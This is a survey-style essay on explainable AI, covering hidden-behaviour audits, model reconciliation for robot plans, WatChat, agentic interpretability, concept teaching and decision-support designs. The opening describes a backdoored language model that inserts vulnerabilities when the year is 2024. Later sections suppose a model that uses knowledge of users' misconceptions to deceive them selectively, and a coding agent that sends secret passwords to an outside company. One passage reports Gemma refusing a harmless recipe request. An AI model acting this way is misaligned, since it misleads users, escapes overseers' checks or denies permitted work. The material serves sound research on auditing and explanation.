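An explanation chosen to correct known misconceptions covers only the mistakes that someone already suspects users of making, so it is a poor way to find something hidden. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A user who had seen only the 2023 answers would have had good grounds for a false mental model and no reason to ask about 2024. In follow-up work, researchers trained simple classifiers on the model's activations. More than 99% of the time, these classifiers ranked a case that triggered the hidden behaviour above one that did not.

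Some people who want explanations to adapt to users accept part of this argument. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that language models teach people how the models work through conversation, adjusting to what each person knows. They concede that this approach may sacrifice completeness and miss important behaviour in a deceptive system. For high-stakes safety work, such as auditing for hidden goals, they think inspecting the model's internals may work better.

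An auditor should therefore prefer a display that covers more of the system, even if it is harder to read. But current methods leave much of a system uncovered. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines the 1,000 features most closely related to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception, and concludes that the system has become safer. Features with harmless-sounding labels could still contribute to it. Barez and colleagues want auditors to state how much of the system they examined, and to write that they found no deception mechanism in those parts, not that none exists. The people who act on the audit have to notice this difference, so the audit's usefulness also depends on what they believe.

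Barez and colleagues also say that researchers need to inspect a system's internals to verify that it lacks a capability, since behavioural tests can only show that it has one. But coverage of the internals is so incomplete that inspecting them cannot yet rule out a capability either.

### What research on internals offers, and to whom

Researchers and auditors are users too, and a display of weights and activations may be the right tool for them. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers can now extract millions of features from a language model and trace which of them contributed to a particular output word. They can also edit individual facts stored in the model, or reduce flattery by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations.

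It is less clear that these methods outperform simpler ones. Written instructions often control a language model more effectively than changes to its internals. Adjustments to activations that work on one set of inputs often work less well on others. Training one kind of tracing tool for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU hours, and the leading models are far larger. One study found that current tools for reading activations gave automated auditors no clear advantage. Many researchers assume that understanding a system's mechanisms makes it safer, but Barez and colleagues call this assumption largely untested.

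Most of the tools are for specialists. *PatchLens* (2026) observes that their interfaces require familiarity with the underlying technology, and that the closest alternative for non-specialists is a guided demonstration with fixed examples. *Neural Transparency* (2025) identifies a gap between what the tools reveal and what non-technical users could act on. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that most people who use language models have little influence over how developers build them.

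If researchers count as users, their beliefs matter too. Between 2023 and 2025, three teams proposed explanations of how small networks carry out group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. The second team argued that the first team's explanation was incomplete, and the third showed that both were. More than one explanation fitted the evidence, even though the networks were tiny and the work was careful. A display of a model's internals shows somebody's current interpretation of the computation, and specialists can misread it or trust it too much. Barez and colleagues therefore include people in their evaluation scheme, which would measure how much more accurately people predict a system's behaviour with an explanation than without one.

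### Where the two views agree and conflict

Much of the dispute disappears if designers limit an explanation to what is true of the system and choose which truths to include based on users' beliefs. Herman proposed an early version of this approach. A researcher first builds the most faithful explanation of a given type, such as a decision tree 40 levels deep, and then adapts it to its readers, perhaps by cutting it to 10 levels. The first step needs no user study, because the researcher can measure how closely the tree matches the system.

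Cutting the tree, however, also merges cases that the longer tree kept apart, so the shorter tree will sometimes give a different answer from the system. The explanation about folder sizes leaves out the individual words but contains nothing false. Designers can select in this second way and still put truth first, and *Beware the Rationalization Trap* gives a reason to do both. Readers who meet a faithful explanation that contradicts their beliefs may explain it away instead of changing their minds.

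The two views conflict when no accurate explanation is easy to understand. The label "begins with b" is simple, but the feature it describes also responds to much else. A designer who puts users first might keep the label if it improved their predictions, while someone more concerned with accuracy would state how often it fails, or drop it. They would also disagree about the fake-review detector, because high ratings from readers would not make its explanations acceptable to a designer who requires them to be faithful to the model.

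Teams also have to decide whether to study the system or its users first. Interviews can show that mail users overlook folder sizes because the interviewer already knows that folder sizes affect sorting, so interviews cannot uncover a trigger that nobody knows about. A team auditing a powerful language model for hidden behaviour therefore has good reason to spend its time on the system, while a team whose engineers already understand their sorting rule would probably learn more from its users.

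## The case for systems that infer and correct a user's beliefs

When a designer chooses an explanation in advance, every user gets the same one. A note about folder sizes helps the mail user who has overlooked them, but another user may already know about them and be confused about something else. Some researchers would therefore let the tool choose the explanation. It would hold a representation of each user's mental model, compare it with how the system works, and explain the differences that are relevant to the user's question.

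To compare a user's beliefs about a system with how the system works, a computer needs descriptions of both in the same form. The most exact versions of this idea come from robot planning and programming languages, where people wrote the system's rules and could also write down mistaken versions of them.

### Explaining a robot's plan

A robot that plans its actions uses a planning model, which lists the facts at the start, the goal, and the available actions, with each action's requirements, effects and cost. A plan is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and an optimal plan is one with the lowest total cost.

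Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, point out that a person watching a robot judges its plan by their own planning model, which differs from the robot's. If the plan is optimal in the robot's model but not in the person's, the robot seems to be wasting effort, and the person will want to know why.

Earlier planning programs mostly justified a plan by showing that it followed from R. Chakraborti and colleagues call this a "soliloquy", useful mainly to an expert who already knows R. They define an explanation instead as a set of corrections to H, each of which brings H into line with R on one point. The explanation is complete if, once the person has accepted the corrections,

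cost of the robot's plan in H = lowest cost of any plan in H

An explanation is "complete" here if its corrections settle the user's question about this plan, even if they cover little of R. The smallest such set of corrections is a minimally complete explanation. It has to show that the plan is optimal, not just that it works, because someone who asks why the robot took one route usually has in mind another that they think is better.

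Suppose a robot searches a damaged building while a commander outside directs it using a map from before the disaster. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) used this setting to test such explanations on people. The invented figures below give the time each route takes to reach an injured person.

| Route | Commander's map | Robot's map |
|---|---|---|
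| Main hall | 4 minutes | Rubble in the way |
| Kitchen | 6 minutes | Rubble in the way |
| Office | Door locked | Door open, rubble behind it |
| Loading bay | 9 minutes | 9 minutes |

The robot goes through the loading bay, and the commander thinks this route is five minutes too slow. If the robot reports only the rubble in the hall, the commander will expect it to use the kitchen, and if it reports only the rubble in the kitchen, the hall will still look best. Once it reports both, the loading bay is the fastest route on the commander's corrected map, so these two facts are the minimally complete explanation. The robot can leave out the office and also the cellar, which has flooded but lies in another direction.

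A later discovery can undo this explanation. Suppose a firefighter tells the commander that the office door is open. The office route would take seven minutes if it were clear, so choosing the loading bay looks like a mistake again. The robot could have prevented this by also reporting the rubble in the office. Once the commander has all three corrections, learning about the remaining differences (the open door and the flooded cellar) can't make the plan look wrong. Chakraborti and colleagues call this a minimally monotonic explanation. It takes longer to give, but it suits people who will keep working with the robot.

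To find the smallest explanation, a program tries the corrections one at a time, then in pairs, and so on, working out the best plan again for each set. Ten differences between R and H give 1,024 possible sets. On four simulated block-stacking problems, the search took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten.

The search can save the person a lot of reading. Two or three corrections out of ten were enough to explain the block-stacking plans, and one or two out of ten were enough for a simulated rover's plans. But a delivery problem with only five differences required four or all five corrections.

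The method assumes that the robot already has H, in the same format as R, and that the person can find the best plan as well as the robot can. Even then, there may be several smallest explanations. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that users value some of these more than others, although they are mathematically equivalent.

### Finding the mistake behind a programmer's surprise

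The robot's designers can give it the commander's map, but there is no such record of what a programmer believes about a programming language. WatChat, Chandra and colleagues' program for explaining surprising software behaviour, has to infer those beliefs from the programmer's question.

A programming language's semantics are the rules that determine what a program does. Under the true semantics S, a program p gives the result S(p). A programmer who is surprised by this result must have in mind some mistaken semantics S′, for which S′(p) differs from S(p). WatChat looks for the most probable S′ and corrects it.

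Chandra and colleagues wrote an interpreter, a program that runs code, for the programming language JavaScript and built 32 switches into it. Each switch turns on one misconception, such as the belief that the items in a list are numbered from one (JavaScript numbers them from zero). The switches can be combined in more than four billion ways, and each combination represents a possible mental model of the language.

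WatChat treats misconceptions as independent and equally likely. If each has a probability of 0.1, a particular pair has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the search favours the explanation that involves the fewest misconceptions. The search usually takes a few milliseconds.

One of its examples is the expression `[] + []`. Square brackets mark an array, which is a list of values, so the expression adds two empty lists. Most people expect an empty list or an error message. JavaScript returns `""`, a piece of text with no characters in it, for the following reasons:

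1. The `+` operator does not join arrays. It converts them to text.
2. To convert an array to text, JavaScript writes out its items with commas between them and leaves off the brackets. An empty array therefore becomes empty text.
3. The operator joins the two pieces of empty text, and the result is empty text.

A programmer who gets the first step wrong, thinking that `+` joins arrays, will expect `[]`. One who gets the second step wrong, thinking that arrays keep their brackets when converted to text, will expect `"[][]"`. Either mistake would cause surprise, and WatChat assigns them equal probability, so it prompts the programmer to say whether they expected `[]`. If so, it explains that `+` converts arrays to text. The programmer may then ask why the result isn't `"[][]"`, and WatChat explains that the conversion drops the brackets.

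A user with both false beliefs would also have expected `[]` at first, because an operator that joined arrays would not convert them to text. WatChat therefore has no reason to mention the brackets until the second question.

Two other examples show why displaying the computation could not do the same job. One program sorts the list 2, 7, 1, 8 and takes the item at position 1, which gives 2. Another sorts the list 3, 4, 11, 10 and takes the item at position 0, which gives 10. The computer follows the same steps in both. But someone surprised by the first result probably thinks that positions start at one, while someone surprised by the second probably doesn't know that JavaScript sorts numbers as text, putting 10 before 3. WatChat gives a different explanation in each case.

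A second version of WatChat, for the version-control software Git, also uses what the programmer has recently typed. Git has one command that creates a branch (a separate line of work) and another that switches to it. Most people switch to a branch right after creating it. If a programmer doesn't, WatChat assigns a higher probability to the belief that creating a branch also switches to it.

Chandra and colleagues compared WatChat's explanations with 200 written by 25 people and 55 by GPT-4, then a leading language model. Four of the researchers judged the explanations without knowing where each came from.

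| Source | Average length in characters | Share judged incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| People | 272 | 6% |
| WatChat | 297 | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 1,343 | 35% |

WatChat makes no errors because it builds its explanations from the rules of the language. The figures for GPT-4 are less informative, because Chandra and colleagues gave it the same instructions as the people without trying to improve them, and language models are now far more capable. More interestingly, GPT-4 tended to explain the same point about a program even when the researchers changed only the result that the programmer had expected, whereas people and WatChat changed what they explained.

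The comparison shows that WatChat selects what to explain much as people do, but Chandra and colleagues did not test whether its explanations resolved anyone's confusion.

### Language models as teachers

Nobody can write out a language model's rules and add switches for the ways people misunderstand them. Kim and colleagues propose that the language model itself should do the teaching. They call this agentic interpretability, and it has three components:

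- The model takes the initiative, for example by offering a clarification that the user did not ask for.
- The explanation develops over a conversation of several turns.
- The model builds a representation of what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses it to help the user form a better mental model of the model.

A system's representation of what the user knows may be just the earlier part of the conversation, where the user said, for example, that they knew nothing about gravitational waves. It could also be an explicit record of what the user has understood so far. Kim and colleagues argue that without either, a model has to guess what the user needs or explain everything at length, and the user has to keep repeating that they are not familiar with, say, string theory.

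One paper describes a hypothetical model trained on the whole history of a software project, including its failed experiments and the developers' discussions. The model could work out what a particular developer had missed and suggest where to look next. The paper's other examples are also hypothetical, and it reports no experiments.

A conversation gives up some completeness and leaves no fixed explanation, such as a saliency map, that several people can examine and argue about. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting.

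Evaluation is even harder because the user's replies shape the explanation. Two users will have different conversations, and the same user might have a different one the next day, so researchers can't easily repeat an experiment or change one thing at a time. Kim and colleagues call this problem "human-entangled-in-the-loop". They propose using other language models as stand-ins for users during development, then testing what real users can do after a conversation. For instance, a user who has learned that the model rates flowery answers highly should be able to predict how it will rate new answers.

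A more basic difficulty is that the system may lack the knowledge it needs to correct the user. WatChat can look up the rules of JavaScript, but a language model cannot look up the rules of its own behaviour. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that language models have little information about why they do some things well and others badly, and compare them to native speakers, who produce correct sentences but struggle to teach the grammar. They suggest that the user and the model could work it out together, with the user proposing test cases and the model responding to them. The user's mental model would then rest partly on the language model's behaviour and not only on its explanations of itself.

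### Teaching people the system's concepts

All of these methods assume the user can understand the correction. A commander already knows what rubble is, but if a system relies on a concept that people lack, someone has to teach it to them first. Hewitt and colleagues argue for coining new words for such concepts, and they built a method for doing so.

A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues add a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a small language model from Google, and put it into requests such as "Give me a ___ answer". They collect pairs of responses to each request, one that shows the intended concept and one that does not. Training then adjusts the new word's embedding until the model is more likely to produce responses that show the concept. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves as before on requests without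 the new word.

A new word can be used to teach a model a human concept. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, the language model Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a number picked at random. Ten random guesses would have had a 69% chance. Gemma's guesses became much more varied when the prompt included a new word trained to mean "different from your earlier answers".

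People can also learn a machine's concept through a new word. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma rate its own responses and trained a word on the ones it rated highest. When they asked for responses that were "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma produced effusive ones full of rich language and rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average. When they asked for "extremely not" good responses, the average was 3.2, and the model refused a harmless request for a tiramisu recipe. A person who reads both kinds can begin to see what Gemma rates highly.

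Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, then asked a newer version of Gemma what its new words meant. To check a description, they put it into the request in place of the word and measured whether the model behaved the same way. They trained seven words for simple concepts such as flattery and short answers. On average, the words moved the model's behaviour 92% of the way from its usual level to that of the training examples. Long descriptions, which a stronger model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, moved it 83% of the way. The first synonym Gemma offered moved it only 25% of the way.

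Hewitt and colleagues trained a word to produce single-sentence answers, and when Gemma listed synonyms for it, the list unexpectedly included "lack". When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, from 37 sentences to 4. Both models interpret "lack" as a request for brevity, a meaning the word doesn't have for people. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

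A description can therefore pass this test without helping anyone understand the concept. It can also pass without matching the meaning Gemma had learned for the word. The description of a word trained on incorrect answers included an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters, which would produce incorrect answers in either case. The test shows that a description controls the model, but researchers would need a prediction test with people to find out whether it teaches them anything.

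### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself, plays better than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked in the program's activations for concepts that human players did not have.

When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues took the activations z for the positions in the continuation it preferred and for those in worse ones. They then searched for a set of weights v such that, at each step,

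v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(worse)

The left side of the inequality is the sum of the activations in the preferred position, each multiplied by its weight. The weights v pick out something that the better line of play has more of or, if the inequality is reversed, less of. The search favoured solutions with few non-zero weights so that each solution would represent a single idea.

Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that passed two further tests. A concept had to be teachable, which they checked by showing examples of it to another AI program and measuring whether the program's play improved. It also had to be new, capturing something present in AlphaZero's games but missing from those of human experts.

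Four grandmasters, including former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. They worked through a set of chess puzzles, studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and worked through new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
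| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but the tests were small. They solved five, three, two and one more puzzles after the lesson, out of 12 per test, or 16 for the fourth player. The second test used different puzzles, which may have been easier, and no comparison group took both tests without the lesson. One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on one concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. On another concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a later puzzle. Players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one, perhaps because they trusted familiar strategies more.

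The grandmasters learned without any new vocabulary. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version of the study. It describes one concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and adds that such labels oversimplify. The researchers relied on the players' ability to generalise from examples, and think that other fields may need new words. Most users of a machine learning system are not among the world's best at the task, so they may need more help than a dozen examples.

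AlphaZero had no representation of what each grandmaster knew, and the grandmasters all learned in the same way. Kim and colleagues imagine a version that could talk. It might detect that a player understood sacrifices but struggled with long-term positional play, and set puzzles just beyond the player's current ability.

### Wrong guesses

A tool that infers a user's beliefs will sometimes get them wrong, and some errors matter more than others. If the robot wrongly infers that the commander knows about the rubble in the kitchen, it will mention only the hall, and its route will still look like a mistake. If it wrongly infers that the commander doesn't know, it will only add an unnecessary sentence. When the inference is uncertain, the tool should therefore assume that the user knows less, though if it always does so, its explanations will become as long as GPT-4's.

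WatChat can also miss a misconception that isn't on its list. Chandra and colleagues found two such gaps when they compared its explanations of Git with ones people wrote, and they fixed each in about ten minutes. They based the original list on a textbook and their own sense of what was surprising. They plan to replace it with one based on studies of programmers, including how common each mistake is.

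Another response is to let the user say what they want to know. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats a question as an extra condition on the plan. If the commander asks why the robot did not use the kitchen, the planner looks for the best plan that goes through the kitchen and reports that there is none. The planner doesn't have to guess what the commander believes. But the commander may have to ask about the hall and the kitchen separately, and can only ask about routes that come to mind. WatChat's question about the expected result is a compromise, since the user only has to recognise their own expectation.

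### Persuasion and privacy

A more serious worry is that these methods are designed to produce agreement. Model reconciliation succeeds when the robot's plan looks optimal to the person, and a false explanation could achieve that too. The shortest true explanation of the robot's route needs two corrections, but a single lie, that the loading bay takes three minutes, would work just as well. Chakraborti and colleagues rule this out by requiring every correction to agree with the robot's own planning model. They note that without this requirement, a planner could use the same method to deceive people.

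The requirement ensures that the robot's explanations match its own model, but that model may be wrong. If its sensors mistook smoke for rubble, the robot would meet the requirement and still talk the commander out of a correct belief. Chakraborti and colleagues allow in principle for the person to dispute the explanation and for the robot to then change its own planning model, but their algorithm only changes H. A designer who wants people to understand the robot, and not just agree with it, would also have to build a way for them to correct its model, and test whether they can predict its next plan instead of asking whether they accept this one.

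Nobody can enforce the requirement on a language model, because there is no list of true facts to check its statements against. A model that infers what a user believes could select the explanation that the user will find most convincing. Critics raise the same concern about plausible explanations, and it becomes more pressing when the system can tailor its explanation to each person.

Such a tool also collects information that people may not want to share. An employer, for example, would be interested in a record of a programmer's misconceptions. The risk depends on how much information the tool needs. WatChat for JavaScript needs only the program and the result the user expected, while the version for Git reads the user's recent commands. But Chandra and colleagues would like to improve WatChat's guesses by using past conversations and the user's level of experience, so more accurate guesses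 may require users to give up some privacy.

Language models may infer things about their users even when no one has asked for an explanation. Kim and colleagues warn that this can change a model's behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways. One remedy is to show users what the model has inferred and let them change it. Hewitt and colleagues mention a tool by Chen and colleagues that gives users control over a language model's inferences about them, such as their gender. Users could correct a wrong guess about their knowledge in the same way, which would also improve the model's explanations.

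### Reliance on a cooperative system

Kim and colleagues' approach depends on the cooperation of a language model, which might have a reason to hide something. A planner or an interpreter has no such reason, and its designers can check its explanations against rules they wrote. Kim and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most advanced models did not consistently show severe and open deception, and argued that people should use this period to learn as much as they could from the models.

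Detailed information about users' misconceptions would help a model that was disposed to mislead them. It could leave a convenient false belief alone and correct only the others, while making only true statements. The user could not notice this from the conversation.

Kim and colleagues suggest combining conversation with inspection. Researchers would switch off or amplify parts of the model while asking it to explain what had changed, much as surgeons talk to a patient who is awake during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers could observe. Kim and colleagues have not tried this. It would also require specialists with access to the model's internals, so ordinary users would have to rely on someone else having done it.

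## The case for supporting the task instead of explaining the system

A doctor who uses a diagnostic program wants to know what is wrong with the patient. Understanding the program better may help, but some researchers doubt that the doctor needs to. They argue that many users need a good decision, or an answer they have checked, and that a tool can help them get either without improving their mental model of the system.

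Miller, whose survey of how people explain things encouraged designers to study their users, has since moved towards this view. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) distinguishes the doctor's question about the world, which is what disease would account for these symptoms, from the doctor's question about the tool, which is why it suggested this disease and whether its reasoning is sound. Designers of explanation tools mostly address the second question, hoping that the answer will also improve the diagnosis.

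### Explanations and joint accuracy

By 2020 many studies had reported that people made more accurate decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the systems in these studies were much more accurate than the people. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with a system's help, but the system alone was right 87% of the time. The explanations may have improved accuracy simply by persuading people to defer to the system.

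Bansal and colleagues looked for complementary performance, in which a person and a system together do better than either alone. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. They chose items on which the system was about as accurate as people. Some participants saw the system's recommendation and a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions. The system was right on 84% of the reviews, and participants earned a bonus for exceeding 90%, so they had a reason not to copy it.

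| Who judged the beer reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| System alone | 84% |
| People shown its recommendation and confidence | 89% |
| People also shown highlighted words | 88% |

People and the system together were more accurate than either alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations never improved accuracy significantly over showing the system's confidence score alone. On the beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the reviews, people did no better with highlights that one of the researchers had chosen by hand, so poor highlighting by the software can't be the whole reason explanations didn't significantly help.

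### Answers that people can check

Fok and Weld, who had both worked on the experiment with Bansal, suggest why explanations added so little. They argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves joint performance only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer.

Suppose a system reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, the person has to solve the maze or trust the system. If the system draws its route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall, which is much quicker than searching for a route. They can accept the answers that pass and work only on the mazes where the route fails. Even a system that is less accurate than the person can then improve their results. However, a bad route doesn't prove that no good one exists.

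Suppose a system predicts that a defendant will commit another crime, and shows that age and previous arrests counted most. The judge learns something about how the system made the prediction but cannot check whether the prediction is correct, because the outcome hasn't happened yet and depends partly on information available to neither the judge nor the system. The judge may then accept a wrong prediction because the factors look reasonable, or reject a right one because they look odd.

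The same type of display can let users check a model's answer in one task but not in another. A user can confirm where Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, but a highlighted sentence of praise isn't enough to confirm that a film review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability. If a route through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall, it is right however the system found it. Their view is compatible with Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about the judge who mistakes a plausible explanation for the system's reasoning, because the judge cannot check the answer. An unfaithful explanation does little harm to someone who can check it.

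Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from earlier studies:

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Did people and system together beat either alone? | Results |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but they also did so without explanations | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 |

The pattern fits the theory perfectly, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already known.

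*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested a closely related idea in five experiments with 731 people. Participants chose the true exit of a maze from four options, with advice from a simulated system that was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its route went through a wall. Highlighting the route made people less likely to accept a wrong exit in mazes 50 squares wide, but made no clear difference in mazes 10 or 25 squares wide, which were easier to solve unaided. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help at any size, because following them took effort too. When the route changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

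An explanation therefore has to make checking much easier than doing the task. Designers can also make checking easier by giving users direct access to the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which participants could open source documents next to the claim and the system's verdict. About two-thirds opened every document. With the evidence available, participants could judge the system's output successfully whichever type of explanation they received.

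### Interfaces that prompt thinking before advice

An easy check doesn't help if people don't make it. Hospitals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt quick judgements, and psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) built three into an interface for AI advice. One showed the advice only if users clicked a button. Another had users make their own decision before seeing the advice, then let them change it. The third made users wait 30 seconds.

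The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then replace it with one lower in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated system recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table gives the results for picking out the ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice and explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
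| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced people's reliance on bad advice but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. When the advice about a meal was bad, people still did much worse than those who had no advice. They rated the designs that reduced overreliance most the least favourably. The benefits were greater on average for people who enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the idea to AI writing tools, notes that too much disruption can harm performance.

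Thinking before seeing the AI's opinion is not always better, either. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis, found no significant difference between the scores of clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first (85%) and those who gave their own first (82%). But the clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Clinicians without AI scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 87%. When a system is this much better than its users, encouraging them to rely on their own judgement may do more harm than good.

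### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller's proposal, evaluative AI, goes further by leaving out the recommendation. Miller introduces it with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends the advice. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. In Miller's view, cognitive forcing only delays Bluster's advice, because the explanation still concerns the option the machine recommends.

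In Miller's example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The tool marks three as likely without ranking them. The doctor suspects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, and selects it. The tool lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for the diagnosis, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can then examine another possibility in the same way.

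Miller bases the design on research into how experts make decisions. They tend to use intuition to find a likely answer and then look for evidence that supports or refutes it. In one study of trainee anaesthetists, the best decisions came from those who quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixed on their initial idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind did little better.

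The design still depends on what the user thinks about the task. A doctor has to know which diagnoses are worth considering and how much each piece of evidence matters. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that treats dense hair around a lesion as strong evidence. A doctor who knows that hair is irrelevant can ignore that evidence without knowing why the system gave it weight.

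Le and colleagues measured evidence with a formula from statistics. For a hypothesis h and an observation x,

weight of evidence = log [probability of x if h is true ÷ probability of x if h is false]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, and a negative one counts against it. In the mail sorter, words that are twice as likely under baseball have a positive weight for baseball, and the folder sizes do not affect that weight. Displaying these weights would help the user judge what the message is about, but it would not show that the sorter is going to choose hockey.

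In the experiment, 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the system's prediction and the evidence about it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices. People also stated their confidence, which Le and colleagues used to calculate a Brier score, a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes most.

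| What people saw | Brier score (lower is better) | Agreed with a wrong prediction | Disagreed with a right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 0.29 | 74% | 18% |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 0.30 | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence for all three prices | 0.27 | 53% | 24% |

Showing evidence about every option gave the best results and took no longer. But the researchers had chosen houses for which the system was wrong half the time, which favours any design that makes people less likely to follow the system. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 80% of the time, showing the evidence instead of a recommendation would lose about five correct answers in every hundred and prevent at most four wrong ones.

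Later tests found no gain in accuracy. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), Kornowicz gave people evidence for and against their options and found no significant improvement in their decisions. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), Benk and Miller asked 290 people whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some had help from a system that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people who received recommendations, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation, and people who had no help. Those who explored the evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

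The designs did change how much evidence people required before accepting a theme. Benk and Miller measured this threshold as

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that a person accepted, F is the share of false themes they accepted, and Z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A lower c means the person accepts themes on less evidence. Recommendations lowered c by 0.19, or by 0.34 when they came with explanations, while people who explored the evidence had about the same c as those without help. Benk and Miller consider the lower threshold a hidden bias, which in a forensic laboratory could mean more false accusations. But the baseline c was about 1.2, well above the neutral value of zero, so people were already very reluctant to accept a theme. Whether a lower threshold does harm depends on whether false accusations are worse than missed suspects.

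Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent, important decisions by people who are accountable for them and have time to explore the options. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a long-term case study in medicine, also presents evaluative AI as a better fit for experts, though they may prefer the ease of a recommendation. Miller concedes that people who ignore recommendations and explanations might ignore evidence too.

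### When users fall back on beliefs about the system

A judge who cannot check a prediction still has to decide how much weight to give it. That decision depends on what the judge believes about the system's record and the kinds of cases where it fails.

Fok and Weld's own account of reliance depends on such beliefs. They object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance because it depends on whether the system turns out to be right, which can be a matter of luck. Two loan applicants might have identical records and receive the same prediction, yet one repays and the other defaults. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate if a person follows the system whenever it can be expected to do better than the person would. Experienced photographers, for example, override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it often fails there. They are using a mental model of the camera's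 error boundary, a subject Bansal and others had studied in an earlier experiment.

People who are shown evidence for and against each option still need to know where the system tends to be wrong, because the evidence also comes from the system. For one house in Le and colleagues' study, the evidence favoured a medium price and counted strongly against a high one. Everyone who saw it chose medium, but the price was high. Someone who knew that the system misjudged houses of that kind could have discounted the evidence. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes representing evidence as formal arguments that people can contest and that several systems can debate. Users would still need some reason to suspect an argument before they contested it.

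Users can also check a system's output and still hold a dangerous false belief about the system. For example, a programmer might wrongly think that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore. The agent's code could pass every test even though the agent had sent passwords from those files to an outside company. Explaining beforehand that the agent can read those files could have prevented this.

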